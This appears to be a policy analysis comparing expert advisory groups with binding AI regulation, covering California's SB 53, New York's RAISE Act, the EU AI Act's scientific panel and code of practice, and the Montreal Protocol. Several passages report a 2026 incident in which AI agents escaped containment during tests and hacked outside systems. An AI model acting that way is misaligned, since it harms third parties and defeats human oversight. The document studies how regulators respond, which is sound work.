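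California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not have to accept such terms. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company, accusing it of obstructing the state's investigations and lacking proper safeguards (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

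No expert group could have done this. The UN Panel analysed the same break-in in its September brief, but it could not compel OpenAI to hand over documents. But the lawsuit is poor evidence that SB 53's reporting duty works, because state officials had already judged that the incident fell below the threshold. Attorneys general could investigate companies long before AI laws existed, so some of the advantage of binding rules comes from older, more general laws.

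### Are companies complying?

Little is known about compliance with the reporting duty. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the state's reporting portal had received any reports. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not answer yes or no. She said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". An empty portal could mean that no incident qualified or that somebody had failed to report one, and outsiders cannot check because they cannot see the reports.

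More is public about the duty under SB 53, California's AI safety law, to follow a safety framework. OpenAI published its framework in May 2026 and promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers, and so broke the law at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI is "confident" it complies. OpenAI had assessed two of the models under an older internal framework, which has no category for loss of control.

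If a court agreed with the Midas Project, three violations would cost OpenAI at most USD 3 million. A year earlier, the advocacy group ARI had objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, which would leave enforcement to journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The case supports that objection, since an outside group noticed the missing tiers. But the group could do so only because the law had made OpenAI publish a promise that others could check.

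OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it asked the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Such a change would also bind its competitors, so a company that already discloses incidents has a commercial reason to support it.

### Speed and revision

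Expert groups are usually, but not always, faster than legislatures. The UN Panel published its first report within four months. However, SB 53's reporting duties came into force six months after Senator Scott Wiener added them to the bill, which is less time than California's working group took to produce its report.

The EU's AI Act is at the other extreme. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Without further delays, the first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. One reason for the postponement was that the experts on standards committees had not finished the technical standards companies needed, despite the binding deadline.

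Definitions also become outdated. Legislators use computing power to identify the most capable models because it is fairly easy to measure. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so capable models increasingly fall below a fixed threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals with suggested thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, all lower than the American states' 10<sup>26</sup>. It cites researchers who think such thresholds may need revising every couple of months.

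An expert group can correct an outdated definition by publishing a new one. In California, the Department of Technology must review SB 53's main definitions of models and developers every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The review does not have to cover the definition of an incident, which caused the trouble in 2026. New York's new office, by contrast, can write detailed rules and consider further reporting requirements without waiting for a new law.

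Rules that are easy to change can also be easy to weaken. Before the RAISE Act had taken effect, New York's legislators cut its penalties from USD 10 million to USD 1 million for a first violation, and from USD 30 million to USD 3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed replacing the whole text with California's wording, and legislators had to bargain to get stricter measures back, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Companies have much less reason to lobby over a nonbinding definition.

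### Where the law stops

According to the OECD, a country must commit to the OECD's AI principles and show that it can nominate knowledgeable experts to join the Partnership. The advisory system covers much of the world, but its members have few obligations and do not have to make any company report anything.

New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A global company would find it hard to keep its main product out of New York, so the law's influence extends beyond the state. Other legislators can also copy a law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California and New York with Illinois, which has passed its own rules on transparency and incident reporting.

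An incident can cause harm in other countries, but reports of it may not reach them. Neither state's law requires a developer to tell the victim of an incident, so neither would have entitled the owner of the hijacked German website to a warning. California's officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. Scholefield and colleagues cite cross-border harm as a reason for international agreements, and add that countries that compete without them may neglect safety. Officials in two countries could exchange reports more easily if they shared the OECD's definition of an incident.

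The US government has actively opposed state rules on frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In October, developers were starting to adopt a voluntary safety framework that President Donald Trump had laid out, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A federal law could eventually replace the states' duties with weaker or stronger ones.

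### Who pays and who answers for mistakes

Expert advice costs governments little because the Partnership's fees are low and many of the experts work without pay. Enforcement requires investigators and lawyers, and a difficult lawsuit could easily cost a state more than a USD 1 million fine would bring in. But New York will charge each large developer a share of the cost of running its new office, so regulation can cost taxpayers less than advice, though companies may pass the expense on to their customers.

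The law has the clearer advantage on accountability. Voters can remove the legislators who wrote a bad rule, and a company can defend itself before a judge. Neither voters nor companies have a comparable way to challenge an expert group, though they have less need for one because the group cannot punish anybody.

The public may still learn less from binding reports than from voluntary ones. Californians cannot obtain incident reports through public records requests, and even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). The legislature reasoned that the details could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That makes sense for an unrepaired security flaw, but less so for an incident that ended a year ago. The public will get an annual summary without company names. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State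 of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later.

### Do expert groups delay regulation?

Supporters of binding rules can point to California. In 2024 eight of the state's members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to stop SB 1047, calling the risks behind it "hypothetical". He vetoed it and asked for expert advice instead, and less than two years later AI agents broke into a company's systems. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but SB 53, the state's later law, requires neither. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years.

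Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he said this, but he is probably right, because the bill would have required reports of events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own, even if the harm had not occurred.

The objection applies more widely because a government can always ask for another study. Companies gain from each month without rules, and a minister who appoints experts appears to be acting. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" that adds a reason for haste, since clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. An expert group that waits for firm evidence before recommending anything could therefore fail even if its report is entirely correct.

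However, the Californian experts are not the main cause of the delay. Newsom vetoed the bill before they had started, and legislators were working on its successor while the experts wrote their report. SB 53 came into force 15 months after the veto, somewhat sooner than "two years" suggests, though the audits are still missing. The legislature, not the working group, narrowed the definition of an incident. The experts did, perhaps unwillingly, make the veto easier to defend by providing a respectable alternative.

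### Does regulation need expert work first?

The opposite argument is that legislators who act before they understand a technology will require the wrong things. Tests of dangerous capabilities are an example. According to Scholefield and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to make such tests valid, reliable and comprehensive, and small changes in a question's wording can significantly change the result. A model that answers biology questions correctly may still be unable to help a beginner build a weapon. If a law required a model to pass such a test before it could be sold, companies would prepare their models for the test, and officials might take a pass as proof of safety.

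*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 writers, warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies. The EU's postponement partly supports this, because its legislators set dates for duties before anyone had written the standards for meeting them. But the EU and California had both consulted expert groups first, and each still had a serious design problem. The experts had supplied general requirements and principles, while the problems came from details such as standards and thresholds.

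In May 2024, more than a year before California passed SB 53, the OECD's experts produced a detailed definition for incident reporting that included near misses. Legislators may have worried, reasonably, that such a wide definition would bring a small office too many trivial reports. They could have addressed this by requiring full reports of serious incidents and a few lines about the rest.

How much expert work should precede a binding rule depends on the consequences of getting the rule wrong. If a reporting duty is too broad, companies write some unnecessary reports and the government can raise the threshold. A badly chosen technical standard may keep useful products off the market or give people false confidence in dangerous ones, and companies that have paid to meet it will resist changing it. Governments can therefore require incident reports while experts are still debating causes,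 but should be slower to prescribe how developers build and test their models.

The Carnegie writers defend SB 53 on similar grounds, saying it will produce evidence for later rules. Some of them have a stake in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led California's working group and has since joined Anthropic, and another writer now works for the office that receives the incident reports. Their argument is sound in principle, but a law can only produce evidence about the events it covers, and SB 53 did not cover the most important event of its first year.

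## Expert groups with a formal role in binding law

Some laws give an expert group a defined task and require an authority to receive or consider the result. The experts still cannot order a company to do anything, but the authority is less free to ignore them than the Partnership's governments were. How much less free depends on the law's wording. If the authority only has to receive a report, it can do nothing further, but if it has to make a decision by a deadline, it must at least take a position.

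Experts have two formal roles under the EU's AI Act. The Act set up a scientific panel that can formally warn the regulator about a dangerous model, and it provided for a code of practice, which the Commission asked independent experts to draft. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that destroy the ozone layer, has relied on expert panels for far longer.

### The EU's scientific panel

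The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel's members help develop ways of testing models, advise on which ones pose a "systemic risk" and are therefore subject to extra rules, and support national authorities that ask for help.

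The Commission opened applications for the panel on 16 June 2025, closed them on 14 September and named the 60 members on 1 June 2026, more than eight months after applications closed. The UN took about three months after its own deadline to choose its Panel.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission's main enforcement powers only began a year later. MLex reported in July 2025 that the Commission meant to rely on the panel's warnings during that year to investigate possible violations. Because of the delay, ten of those twelve months had passed when the Commission appointed the experts.

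The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of the experts to be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. Each country should have at least one expert if a suitable person applies. The European Commission lists 49 nationals of these countries among the 60 members, one more than the minimum. All 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway have at least one member on the panel, but Liechtenstein has none. The other 11 members include two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one Chinese national.

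Geography limits the choice of experts more for this panel than for the UN Panel, since even an outstanding fourth candidate from Germany or Sweden has to wait on a reserve list. But national authorities will also use the panel, and a government may trust it more readily if one of its members knows the country's language and institutions.

### How independent the members are

An expert on the panel must be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, if the job or contract could affect the expert's independence. The rule applies during the two-year term, so people who have left a company can join, such as Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work for OpenAI. They bring some of the inside knowledge that the UN Panel gets from current company employees, but they are not paid by a company they may have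 to assess.

The rule is less clear about an expert whose employer has a contract with a developer. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic. This work gives him rare experience of what the AI Office needs to know. Developers can also be useful partners to his organisation, because they decide which outsiders get early access. The secretariat has to manage such conflicts case by case and can keep a member off a particular task.

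The rule does not cover campaigning organisations. The panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, the non-profit that won the Responsible AI group's tender in 2020. In November 2026, The Future Society and others urged EU leaders to use the Commission's full powers against developers, including fines and removal from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Wanting strict enforcement is not a financial interest, but a company facing an investigation would probably cite this advocacy.

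The EU has given organised interests a separate body, the Advisory Forum. Uuk reports that its members elected two co-chairs in November, one to represent commercial views and the other to represent non-commercial views. This is a tidier arrangement than the UN's, which puts company employees and independent scientists on the same panel.

The Commission has considerable influence over the panel. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, provide the secretariat, and the panel can adopt rules of procedure only with the secretariat's agreement. The members recommend a chair and a vice-chair, whom the Commission appoints. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish specialist in AI risk, as chair. The Commission also selects the members who carry out each task, after consulting the chair.

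The Commission pays experts for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no fee for work they start themselves, such as preparing a warning about a model. Members may prepare a warning at any time, including about a problem that the AI Office has overlooked, but they have a financial reason to answer the office's questions first.

### What a qualified alert can do

The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert". *Article 90* of the Act lets the panel send one to the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. An alert on the second ground could help identify a company that had failed to declare a very powerful model.

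An alert has to name a contact at the company and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The experts may include information that they gathered themselves. If they need internal documents, they can ask the Commission to demand them from the company, but need more support from their colleagues than a single worried member could provide:

| | Request for a company's documents | Qualified alert |
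|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | The member leading the task, authorised by at least 20 of the 60 | At least 31 of the 60 |
| Who decides | The AI Office assesses the request, and the Commission issues it | The AI Office |
| Deadline | Two weeks from a complete request | Two weeks from a complete alert |
| Reasons for a refusal | The AI Office must state them | The regulation does not require any |

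After an alert, the AI Office has to evaluate the evidence and decide whether to act. It can demand information from the company, have experts evaluate the model, or ask the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can also place the model in the systemic-risk category. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office has to inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it launches any of these measures. It must also have three panel members appointed to advise on them.

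Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers, but it does not have to. If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert, and the experts cannot appeal or stop a release. The AI Office can also delay the two-week deadline by asking for more information, because the alert does not count as complete until the panel has supplied it.

The difference in the last row of the table is hard to justify. The AI Office must explain why it has refused to ask a company for documents, but not why it has dismissed a warning from a majority of the panel about a dangerous model. The regulation also doesn't require it to tell the AI Board when it closes an alert. A written explanation, even a confidential one, would take little effort and make it much harder to close an alert for political reasons.

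One reason to require a majority is that an alert could damage a company even if it turned out to be wrong, so one or two experts should not be able to issue it alone. But 31 people have to be convinced by evidence that may be incomplete, and some may be slow to reply in an emergency. It would help if the panel allowed a "silence procedure", as it can, in which members who do not object count as agreeing.

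### The panel's first months

The panel does not appear to have issued an alert by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of the 23 November meeting, describes what the experts had contributed to enforcement but mentions no alert. The regulation does not expressly require anyone to announce an alert, so outsiders cannot completely rule one out.

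The AI Office has started investigating without an alert. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later told the panel that the requests went to providers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

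On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about that summer's break-ins, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

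The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies to report every case in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU had been affected and what they had changed as a result. This was a smaller step than a formal alert, but it may have been more useful. The AI Office was already interested in the incidents, so an alert would have told it little new, whereas an expert who knows how such tests run can write questions that a company cannot answer with a general description of its procedures. Alerts would matter more if the AI Office had missed a problem or hesitated to pursue an American company for fear of a trade dispute.

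The law may limit the investigation more than the panel's rules do. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and Constantin reports that lawyers argue the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If a court agreed, the panel might have no legal basis for an alert about an unreleased model, even one that had already attacked somebody. The Commission is investigating anyway, and the question won't be settled until a court rules on it.

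### How experts wrote the code of practice

The panel helps to enforce duties that the Act describes only in broad terms. For example, the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. European standards bodies needed years to write detailed standards, so legislators provided for a code of practice to give guidance in the meantime. The AI Office organised the drafting, and independent experts wrote the text.

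Almost 1,000 participants joined the opening plenary, which the AI Office held online on 30 September 2024. They included AI developers, other companies, rights holders, academics and civil society organisations. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups:

- Transparency and copyright, under Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor.
- Identifying and assessing systemic risks, under Matthias Samwald, who researches AI at the Medical University of Vienna.
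- Technical measures against those risks, under Yoshua Bengio.
- Risk management inside companies, under Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

The chairs published a first draft on 14 November 2024, six weeks after the plenary, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. Participants commented on each draft in writing, and the working groups met to discuss it. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, but the final text did not appear until 10 July. Companies had just over three weeks to study it before their duties began on 2 August.

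Unlike in a normal consultation, the people who collected the comments did not work for the government. The chairs decided which objections to accept and had to give reasons that would make sense to both developers and campaigners. Their text was more constrained than the International AI Safety Report because it had to stay within the Act, and the Commission and the member states had to judge whether it was adequate, which both did on 1 August 2025.

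The finished code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The longest chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies whose models pose a systemic risk. These companies promise, among other things, to write a safety framework, test their models before release, let outsiders evaluate the models in many cases, and report serious incidents.

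Expert drafting evidently brought the Act's broad duties closer to something a company could carry out, but the Code still left a lot to interpret. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers only one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It explains how a provider should divide up four jobs: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and checking independently that they have done so. The report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a checklist.

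Four of the 13 people who wrote the code now sit on the scientific panel: Bengio, Samwald, Céline Castets-Renard and Markus Anderljung. They know better than the rest of the panel what each commitment was supposed to mean. But they may be reluctant to conclude that one of their own measures does not work, so other members should lead any review of it.

### Who signed and what signing does

By early August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Most of the 26 were much smaller firms, and the safety chapter has little practical effect on them because they do not train models large enough for it to cover. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, objecting that the copyright rules went too far and that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign.

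Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet their obligations under the Act whether or not they sign. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply. Companies that do not sign have to show compliance by other means, and the Commission warned that they might receive more requests for information. The Commission also takes a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

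Signing the code does not prove compliance with the Act. The Act gives a formal presumption of conformity to companies that follow the official European standards, once these exist, but not to those that follow the code. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code but still had to answer the AI Office's questions about the incidents of 2026. The Commission did promise that, during the first year, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not carried out every commitment immediately as acting in good faith and would help them comply.

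The code therefore has more force than the Partnership's reports but less than a law. The Commission can strengthen it with an implementing act that gives it general validity across the EU. A company like Meta would then find the experts' text much harder to avoid.

### Complaints about access and influence

Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that large developers had privileged access. The chairs held separate workshops with model providers, while most civil society participants had to submit questions online and vote for the ones they wanted answered. In a meeting with hundreds of people, a small charity could easily have none of its questions answered.

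The Commission justified the workshops by saying that the code was mainly addressed to model providers. They would have to carry out the measures, and only they could tell the chairs whether a proposed test was technically possible. Everyone could comment in writing on each draft. The providers' role is a good reason to hold the workshops, but it does not explain why civil society could not have had equivalent meetings of its own.

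Changes to the text are better evidence of influence than access is. In the third draft, the chairs made it optional for companies to consider several risks, including large-scale discrimination. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that same month, and campaigners accused the chairs of giving in to industry. The final code partly reversed the change. Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but only four risks are compulsory in every assessment: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

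Organisations representing authors, musicians and publishers were among the least satisfied. In a joint statement at the end of July 2025, they called the result a missed opportunity to protect their rights. The chairs could do little about this, because a code cannot give rights holders more than EU copyright law does.

Developers complained that the experts had gone too far. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Google signed, but warned that the Act and the code might slow AI development in Europe. In early July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked the Commission to pause important parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused to delay the duties for general-purpose models, and Mistral signed the code a few weeks later.

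Complaints from both sides are weak evidence of balance, because companies have a reason to complain about any rule and a campaigner's objection may be correct. It matters more that nearly all the leading Western developers signed a text obliging them to let outsiders examine their safety work. They would hardly have agreed to this in 2023, although the threat of enforcement probably persuaded them more than the quality of the drafting.

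### Research bought by an enforcer

Under the code, companies largely assess their own models. In the open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and the other organisations objected that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. The AI Office had started to buy some of that capacity in 2025, through a tender worth about EUR 9 million for technical assistance on AI safety.

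Five of the tender's six lots each cover one type of danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society. For each of these, the contractor helps the AI Office work out how harm could arise, develops tests, writes procedures for assessing risk and monitors new developments. The sixth lot is for software that lets officials run tests on AI agents. The lots are worth an average of about EUR 1.5 million each.

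At its November meeting, the panel divided the subject in almost the same way, discussing evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and effects on society, weapons risks, and loss of control. This suggests a workable division of labour, in which contractors build and run the tests full-time and the experts judge whether the tests measure anything important.

The Responsible AI group wanted a catalogue to help it choose projects, but an enforcer such as the AI Office may have to defend the research it buys in court. If the Office restricts a model because it failed a test, the company may challenge the decision. Its lawyers will ask whether another laboratory could repeat the test and who paid the people who ran it. The contractor therefore has to keep more records than an ordinary policy study needs.

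Publication is also harder, because outsiders need to see a test to judge it, but a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass. The AI Office could reasonably publish the method and keep the questions confidential.

Conflicts of interest pose the same problem as in 2020, but the stakes are higher. Few organisations know how to test a model for loss of control, and several panel members have worked for one of those organisations. An institute could build a test under contract while its employee on the panel advised the AI Office on the test's quality. The panel publishes declarations of interest, which make such overlaps easier to find than they were in the Partnership's tenders.

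### The Montreal Protocol's assessment panels

The Montreal Protocol gives experts regular work and governments a quick way to act on it. Article 6 requires governments to review the treaty's controls at least every four years, based on the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each review, and the panels must report within a year of being convened.

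One of the three panels assesses the state of the ozone layer, another the effects of ozone loss on health and nature, and the third the technology and cost of replacing harmful substances. Each has several co-chairs, from both developed and developing countries, who organise the experts and present their findings to governments. The third panel also answers specific questions from governments between the main reviews.

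Governments can respond by amending the treaty or by adjusting it. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds a country only after that country ratifies it. Tightening the timetable for a substance already covered requires only an adjustment. Governments try to agree on an adjustment by consensus, with a qualified majority vote as a last resort. It becomes binding on every party about six months after official notification, without ratification.

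The adjustment of 2007 is a good example. It concerned HCFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners, which had replaced the more destructive CFCs. They damage the ozone layer less, but their use was growing quickly in developing countries. The process went roughly like this:

1. In its 2006 assessment, the scientific panel compared how several additional measures, including an earlier end to HCFC production, would speed up the ozone layer's recovery.
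2. Late that year, governments asked the technology and economics panel to study the HCFC problem and the benefits of acting sooner.
3. In early 2007 several governments proposed faster timetables.
4. The technology panel reported in August on what an earlier phase-out would achieve and on practical ways to cut emissions.
5. In September governments met in Montreal and agreed on a new timetable, which took effect in May 2008.

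| Duties of developing countries | Old timetable | New timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on production and use | 2016 | 2013 |
| First cut | None before the final phase-out | 10 per cent by 2015 |
| Further cuts | None | 35 per cent by 2020, 67.5 per cent by 2025 |
| Phase-out | 2040 | 2030, with a small allowance for servicing equipment until 2040 |

Governments negotiated these dates after the experts told them what different timetables would achieve and whether industry could manage them. Developing countries accepted the faster cuts partly because a fund paid for by richer countries would help with the cost. But the experts' findings did reach people who had to hold a review and could change a binding number, while the Partnership's experts had neither advantage.

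This would be hard to copy for AI. Scientists can measure ozone and the chemicals that destroy it, and can calculate fairly well how cutting those chemicals will affect ozone. No comparable measure exists for the danger of an AI model. Training compute is the closest substitute, but a fixed limit on it goes out of date, unlike a limit on tonnes of HCFCs.

The ozone treaty also dealt with a limited number of chemicals, and companies could sell substitutes for most of them. When governments tightened the timetable, refrigeration could continue with different refrigerants. Highly capable AI models have no obvious substitute that offers the same benefits without the risks. Governments that regard AI as a source of military and economic power also have more reason to refuse a limit or cheat on it.

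Many members of the technology panel and its committees have come from companies that made or used the chemicals, because they knew which substitutes worked. The EU excludes the equivalent people from its scientific panel, so it gives up a source of knowledge that proved valuable in the ozone negotiations.

A four-year cycle would also be far too slow, since several generations of models now appear each year. But the link between a scheduled expert review and a number that governments can change without writing a new law is worth copying. The AI Act already has a simple version of this link. The Commission can change the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations through a delegated act, a faster procedure in which the European Parliament and the member states can still object. The scientific panel advises on which models should count as a systemic risk, but unlike the Montreal Protocol, the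 Act does not require an expert assessment before each review.
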